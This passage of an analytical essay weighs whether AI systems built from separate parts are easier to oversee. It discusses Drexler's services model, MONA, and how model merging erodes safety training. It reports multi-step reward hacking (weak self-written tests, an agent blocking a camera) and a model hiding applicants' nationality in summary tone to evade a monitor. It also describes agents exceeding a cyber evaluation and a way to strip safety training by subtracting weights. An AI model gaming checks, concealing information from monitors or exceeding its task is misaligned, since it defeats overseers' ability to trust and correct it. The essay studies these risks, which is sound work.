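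Moonshot gives credit assignment and unstable training as its reasons for freezing the sub-agents. If the orchestrator asks ten sub-agents for one fact each and a single wrong fact makes the final answer wrong, joint training with a single outcome reward would penalize all ten, including the nine that were right. It would also reinforce a sub-agent's mistake when the final answer was correct anyway. With the sub-agents frozen, the reward can change only how the orchestrator divides and assigns the work.

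The orchestrator still had trouble learning from the final result. It tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The developers therefore added two rewards:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards the creation of sub-agents, and r_finish rewards completed subtasks. Without r_finish, the orchestrator could earn reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the final result counted by the end. Separating the orchestrator from its sub-agents reduced one credit assignment problem, but the developers still needed reward shaping for the other.

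They also limited the number of critical steps, which measures how long the work takes when sub-agents run at the same time:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

In each stage, only the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent count. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the total for the stage is 31. Splitting the longest job in half between two sub-agents reduces the total to 16, but adding sub-agents for trivial jobs doesn't reduce it.

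Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent, which had itself learned to use tools from outcome rewards. For one benchmark, it also tested the single agent with a fixed rule that discards the accumulated history when the agent's context, the text it can work with at once, fills up. Scores are in percent:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent, fixed rule | Trained orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
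| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

The report emphasises the gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp. The fixed rule alone achieved 14.3 of those points, so trained orchestration added only 3.5, although it needed fewer critical steps. The large gain on the internal benchmark is less surprising, because Moonshot designed the benchmark's tasks to reward working in parallel. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

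The discard rule is the closest thing in the report to a fixed workflow, and it controls only the agent's memory. Moonshot did not test a complete workflow with subtasks a person had chosen in advance, or train the sub-agents together with the orchestrator for comparison. The results therefore support delegating work, but not the claim that freezing the sub-agents was better than joint training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls K2.5 the most openly documented industrial example of a trained orchestrator, but notes that outsiders can't reproduce the details of its data and ablations.

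The sub-agents are also copies of one general model with different assignments, not separately trained skills like the bottle robot's. In the same project, Moonshot found benefits in training abilities together. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a text-only knowledge test, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%.

Another system, s3, reverses the arrangement by training a sub-agent and freezing the main model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the sub-agent as a searcher that finds documents for the main model, which then answers the question. The searcher's reward is the main model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from the usual fixed workflow, which searches once and passes on whatever it finds. The reward is therefore zero if both sets of documents lead to a correct answer, and −1 if only the fixed workflow's documents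 do. The survey describes this method as far more data-efficient than training a complete agent, which makes sense if the main model can already answer once it has the right documents.

### How the balance shifts as data grows

Mobileye's distinction between bias and variance helps explain why the better design changes over time. Suppose separately trained parts learn from an amount m of data for the parts, and an end-to-end model learns from an amount n of data for the whole task. As a rough model, their error rates are

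$$E_{\text{parts}} = b + \frac{v}{m}, \qquad E_{\text{whole}} = \frac{w}{n}$$

where b is the error caused by information lost between the parts, and v and w measure how much data each design needs. Say that b is 4% and that data for the parts is so plentiful that v/m is only 1%. The parts then have an error rate of 5%, however little data exists for the whole task. If w/n is 20% with 5,000 hours of whole-task data, it drops to 5% with 20,000 hours and to 1% with 100,000. Below 20,000 hours the parts are better, and above it the whole is.

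Real error rates level off before they reach zero, so the lines may cross much later or not at all. The crossing point can also move. Language models improved the translation half of cascades, which helped cascades regain their lead at IWSLT just as direct models were catching up. SpeechLLMs then needed less whole-task data because they started from trained parts.

Whether data is scarce also depends on what a developer needs it for. Tesla's recordings of human drivers cover ordinary trips very well, but a vehicle cutting across three lanes of a motorway is rare in any collection. Waymo and Mobileye both use simulation to fill such gaps. Agent developers can generate as many attempts at a whole task as they can pay for, but each attempt provides little information when the reward depends only on the outcome.

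These comparisons provide little evidence about task length. Papi and colleagues tested systems on whole talks as well as single sentences, but this is a weak test of a long chain of dependent steps, because a longer talk mostly adds more sentences to translate and a mistake in one seldom ruins the next. The comparisons of cars and agents didn't vary length independently of other factors. Length may still matter because it affects how many examples are available. Ten thousand hours of experience contain 3.6 million ten-second utterances but only 1,250 eight-hour software projects. If a model needs roughly as many examples of each, developers will have enough data to train on whole utterances long before they have enough for whole projects.

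## Whether systems built from parts are easier to oversee

Papi and colleagues could trace translation errors to one component because the recogniser passed a readable transcript to the translator. Waymo's engineers can likewise look at the objects and road layout that their driving model produces. Some AI safety researchers argue that such divisions could also let people control a system even if it became far more capable than any person, because each part would have a limited job and people could read what the parts send one another.

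*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) set out the best-known version of this idea. Drexler expected developers to build many AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, rather than the single agent with an open-ended goal that worried many safety researchers. Together, the services would eventually cover almost every task, including the development of new services. He used translation as an example of a service that could be superhuman and still safe. He had no objection to end-to-end training within a service, but thought broad abilities were best built by combining focused ones.

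In this design, an overseer can restrict the information and resources each service receives and have services compete or check each other's work. Drexler claimed only that these measures reduce the problem of controlling advanced AI. He also warned that the services could empower bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent.

For the plan to work, training on a bounded task has to produce a system with bounded aims, and people have to be able to tell from the interfaces what the parts are doing. The combined system also has to perform well enough that companies don't replace it with a less divided one.

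### From short tasks to limited aims

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman argue that a system trained on short tasks has no reason to develop long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that earns a reward for each module that passes its tests. Once deployed, the system also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward for it, and pass easily from then on. They consider this worry unfounded, because training maximised the reward for each task separately and never rewarded a sacrifice on one task for a gain on a later one.

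One example is the language model GPT-3, which learned to predict one token at a time. Suppose such a model writes "blah" over and over, and gives each of the first ten repetitions a probability of 1 in 1,000. Those ten tokens add about 100 bits of loss in total, and later repetitions add almost none because they have become predictable. A thousand tokens of ordinary text, at about three bits each, add 3,000 bits. A model that planned ahead to minimise its total loss would fill the page with "blah". GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training never added up the loss over text it had generated itself.

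Barak and Edelman expected developers to keep training powerful systems on short objectives, since the signal from a distant reward may shrink exponentially with the horizon. They argued that the weakness of end-to-end training on long tasks is good for safety. But they wrote when reinforcement learning had little success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now train language models with outcome rewards on long software tasks, so the argument is much less reassuring about those models.

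Training in short episodes might also fail to produce short-term goals. A reader commenting on the forum version of *AI will change the world but won’t take it over* pointed out that human programmers finish short tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, such as being happy or having nice things. A programmer who cares only about the module and one who wants the salary would earn the same reward for finishing it. Barak and Edelman acknowledge in a footnote that such training could accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think avoiding this is easier than giving the right goals to a system meant to care about the long term.

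Another commenter replied that existing AI systems already stayed within their tasks, because they did one well-defined thing, ran for a limited time and kept no memory between uses. The first commenter thought this was only because they weren't general enough yet. Later events favour the first commenter's view. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had a limited task, a cyber evaluation, and went far outside it. This is a good reason to doubt that giving a capable system a limited task also limits what it will do to complete it, though it isn't a clean test of Barak and Edelman's claim, since those agents had probably practised on long tasks.

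### Training each step on an overseer's judgment

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether short-sighted training prevents the kind of scheme that Barak and Edelman's programmer could have used. They call it multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers don't want, through two or more steps that work only in combination.

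Ordinary reinforcement learning also reinforces an action for the rewards that come after it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes those later rewards and puts an overseer's opinion in their place. In situation s_i, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the agent takes it.

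This resembles reward shaping, except that experience never corrects the overseer's guess. If the overseer of the bottle robot approves a grip that makes pouring impossible, the robot will keep using that grip no matter how much water it spills. Farquhar and colleagues accept this disadvantage because the same restriction stops the agent from learning that a harmful early step pays off later.

In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. For a function that checks whether a number is prime, the model could write ten correct tests that all use prime numbers, and code that always answers "yes" would pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write simple tests and poor code of this kind.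 With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also reinforced writing those tests. The model tried the trick under both methods, but MONA didn't reinforce it. One weakness of the experiment is that the researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve. They think this affected how the model explored.

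The researchers used a grid world to test longer sequences. An agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The attempt ended once a camera detected a box going in. An honest agent that pushes in one box in 10 steps earns 0.9 points. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both boxes, earning 1.7 points even if that takes 30 steps. When the overseer's approval was accurate, an agent that optimised only the next step pushed in one box and stopped, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do its job well. Even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

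The results partly support the inference from bounded training to bounded behaviour, but only for harm that takes several steps to set up. MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating in one step, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can still judge accurately. The method also can't prevent an agent from pursuing goals it picked up elsewhere in training, because it only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would add.

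MONA may also make a system less capable. AlphaGo, a Go program, once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that depended on those players' approval would be very unlikely to have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because monitoring them seemed sufficient and the possible harm was limited. The case for MONA may be stronger now, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in more than one step when it used intermediate submissions to learn about the tests.

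### What a readable interface can hide

*MONA* also includes an experiment that tests the hope about interfaces. A language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approve or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. This setup resembled two services communicating in plain English. A separate model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any mention of nationality.

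The researchers built the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it should have been able to without using the nationality, yet the monitor detected almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions changed too.

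The summaries conveyed the applicant's nationality through their tone. One applicant, a teacher, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary listed her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When it described her as English, the summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Either summary could be an honest reading of the same numbers, so the code is visible only when the two are compared. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using that information.

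The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and instead encoded it in the tone, probably because it tended to avoid the subject before this training.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a slightly earlier forum post, had predicted something similar. According to the post, chains of language-model calls are relatively safe as long as each model only imitates human text, because people can read the reasoning passed from one call to the next. If developers reward the final result, the models may learn to write text that looks logical but carries extra information. The loan experiment supports this prediction, although it used a 2024 model and an artificial task in which hiding information gave an unusually large advantage.

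Freezing one part did not solve the problem. In a variant of the experiment, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the researchers used that decision as the approval for each summary. The summary writer soon learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model. Moonshot froze the sub-agents while training Kimi K2.5's orchestrator on final results, and s3's developers did the reverse. The loan experiment doesn't show that either system hides information this way, but it does show that a trained part can learn to exploit a frozen one.

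Engineers can change one fact in the input and check whether the message passed between parts changes, or have another model rewrite every summary in neutral language before the decision-maker reads it. Both are much harder inside a single network, where information passes between layers as thousands of numbers. An interface between parts therefore makes inspection easier if engineers experiment with it, but reading the messages may not be enough.

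### Whether divided systems can compete

The main objection to Drexler, as Ngo (2019) put it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. The same tradeoff appears in MONA, where larger steps make the agent more useful but are harder for the overseer to judge.

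Ngo also doubted that many complex tasks can be divided at all. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments. He didn't object to a system that developed its own modules, but he expected that requiring people to specify the modules and their interfaces, or even to understand them, would be uncompetitive. He noted that if any internal division counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one too.

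The evidence from systems already in use is mixed. Speech translation divides neatly into steps because the intermediate result, a transcript, already had a name and a format, though no such format exists for tone of voice. Cascades, which transcribe speech and then translate the text, still match the best SpeechLLMs in translating words. Waymo's engineers can inspect only some of what passes through its jointly trained network, so they can't see everything that influences the car.

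Ngo also worried about the orchestrator, the service that combines others to perform arbitrary new tasks. It needs broad knowledge of the world, the ability to plan, and long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. If it has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to achieve them, and the design will have moved the open-ended agent to the top of the system instead of removing it. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the orchestrator into bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether such a division can compete. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, which learned from final results, is an early and mild case of what Ngo feared.

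In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that competition will remove human overseers too. A tool AI in his sense only gives information, and a person decides what to do with it. Branwen uses Amdahl's law, which says that if a step takes a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times as fast. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, faster software can at most double its speed. The better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person.

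Branwen adds that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, so in principle it is never worse than a tool. But he says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploring. These conditions become hard to meet when rewards are sparse and tasks are long, and Branwen calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. If returns to long-horizon training decline, his argument from intelligence becomes weaker, but his economic argument is unaffected.

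But Branwen's argument is mainly against keeping people in the loop, not against dividing a system into parts. Kimi K2.5's swarm has many parts and still acts without a person approving each step. A company could give up human approval for speed and still keep its interfaces, logs and automatic checks.

Barak and Edelman think that people with good short-term tools can compete with an AI that plans for the long term. They compare a firm run by a human with AI engineers and advisors to one run entirely by AI. They argue that advanced methods gain less over simple rules the further ahead they predict, as in weather forecasting. They also cite Swedish data in which doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average on a cognitive test, and the heads of the largest companies in the data only about 0.85. These scores are weak evidence about AI because they compare people within a fairly narrow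 range, and boards choose executives for many other qualities. The argument about prediction is stronger, but an AI could beat its human competitors by making many good short-term decisions without predicting far ahead.

Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services would take over most intellectually difficult jobs well before any unified superhuman system existed, and that a system of services would be significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent of similar power. But he doubted that the safer design would last, because he thought someone would eventually build the unified agent and he didn't trust international coordination to prevent it.

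### When every part comes from the same model

Critics have since pointed out that Drexler overlooked foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. His report appeared a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, when companies could still expect to train a new model for each service. The economics now favour general training. Suppose training a model from scratch for one task costs $1 billion. A hundred services would then cost $100 billion. If a general model instead costs $990 million and each adaptation costs $10 million, the same hundred services would cost about $2 billion.

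This means an engineer can no longer assume that a part lacks an ability just because its task doesn't require it. A translation network trained only on pairs of sentences couldn't plan a cyberattack, but a foundation model instructed to translate may well be able to, and only its instructions and later training restrict it to translation. Most everyday uses of language models still support Drexler's argument that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task.

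Shared origins also make checks between parts less reliable. If a worker and its critic are copies of one model, a request that misleads the worker may mislead the critic too. Such copies are therefore unlikely to have the nearly independent failures that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's calculation required. But if a few companies supply all the foundation models, regulators have fewer developers to supervise.

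Drexler revisited his report in 2023 and thought its general model still fitted reality quite well. He admitted he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise and write code. He thought this general ability made it easier to create focused roles. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a unified general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, and that such agents might be easier to reach than he had thought. He was concerned that a language model can readily play the part of a harmful agent. Still, he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents were more valuable or safer than task-focused ones. He thought developers could use training and prompts to make copies of a model differ, and could decide whether the copies communicate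 or remember anything.

### When specialists become one network

A company that keeps its specialists behind a router can record which one handled a request, test it alone and switch it off. Merging the specialists into one model, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V4, removes these options. Even before the merge, DeepSeek's specialists didn't expose the intermediate steps of a long task, because each covered a whole subject.

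Merging models may also weaken their safety training, which teaches them, for example, to refuse dangerous requests. *AlignMerge* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as a small but precisely structured change to the weights that steers a model towards refusing dangerous requests and barely affects ordinary ones. Such a change is easy to disturb. Suppose a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests and a company requires at least 90%. Three specialists trained from it each lose four percentage points, so all of them pass at 91%. If the company adds all three sets of weight changes to the original model and the losses add up, the merged model refuses only 83% and fails.

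Something like this example does happen, although the example assumes that the effects add. Roy and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which common merging methods produced badly misaligned models even from components that were safe individually. They quote that study's main conclusion, that one bad model "spoils the bunch". A single unsafe specialist can largely determine how safely the merged model behaves while hardly changing the merged model's scores on ordinary tasks, so a developer who monitors only capability would miss the problem.

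Roy and colleagues try to prevent this by including safety in the merging objective. With δ for the change from the original model to the merged one, and Δ_k for the change that produced specialist k, they minimise

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \|\delta - \Delta_k\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{align}} \|P\delta\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{bud}}\,[\max(0,\ A_{\min} - A)]^2$$

The first term keeps the merged model close to the specialists. The second penalises movement in the directions that matter most for safety, as specified by P. The last applies only if a safety score A falls below a minimum. Distances count for more in sensitive directions. In the paper's two-dimensional example, moving one unit in the sensitive direction counts as much as three in the other.

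They report better safety and equal or better performance than the best specialist, across five model families of modest size. But their safety score measures how clearly the network separates safe from unsafe text internally, and the method optimises this score as part of its objective, so we would expect it to improve. Their results for toxic language and the ratings from a language-model judge are better evidence of safety.

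The merging method can also affect how safe the combined model is and how well it performs. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a way to restore safety after specialised training by merging a model with a safer one, but only in the layers where the two have diverged. Simple averaging in those layers and a close variant gave similar results. TIES, a common method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the rest, improved safety in one experiment, with Llama 2 on school mathematics. In the other experiments it made the model worse at its task, and in some cases more harmful. The cause is unexplained, but if safety training consists of small weight changes, TIES could remove some of them.

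*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging each of two instruction-tuned models, which had learned to follow requests and behave acceptably, with the base model it came from. As the share of the base model increased, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one of the models. The merged models therefore lost some of the restraint that instruction tuning had added, but gained no dangerous knowledge. The paper argues that this creates no new risk when the base model is already public, because anyone can already use it. That argument doesn't apply to a company that has kept its base model private and accidentally removes some of its safety training by merging.

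Someone could also remove safety training on purpose. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the arithmetic for adding safety training also works in reverse. Anyone with a model's weights from before and after that training can subtract the difference.

These experiments all merged weights, so the results apply only indirectly to the models that DeepSeek and several other developers built using distillation. Distillation lets a developer include safety specialists among the teachers, as Solar Open 2's developers did, but each prompt usually goes to only one teacher. A request to write harmful software involves both coding and safety. If the coding specialist has become less likely to refuse such requests, the student's answer may depend on which teacher the developer assigned to them.
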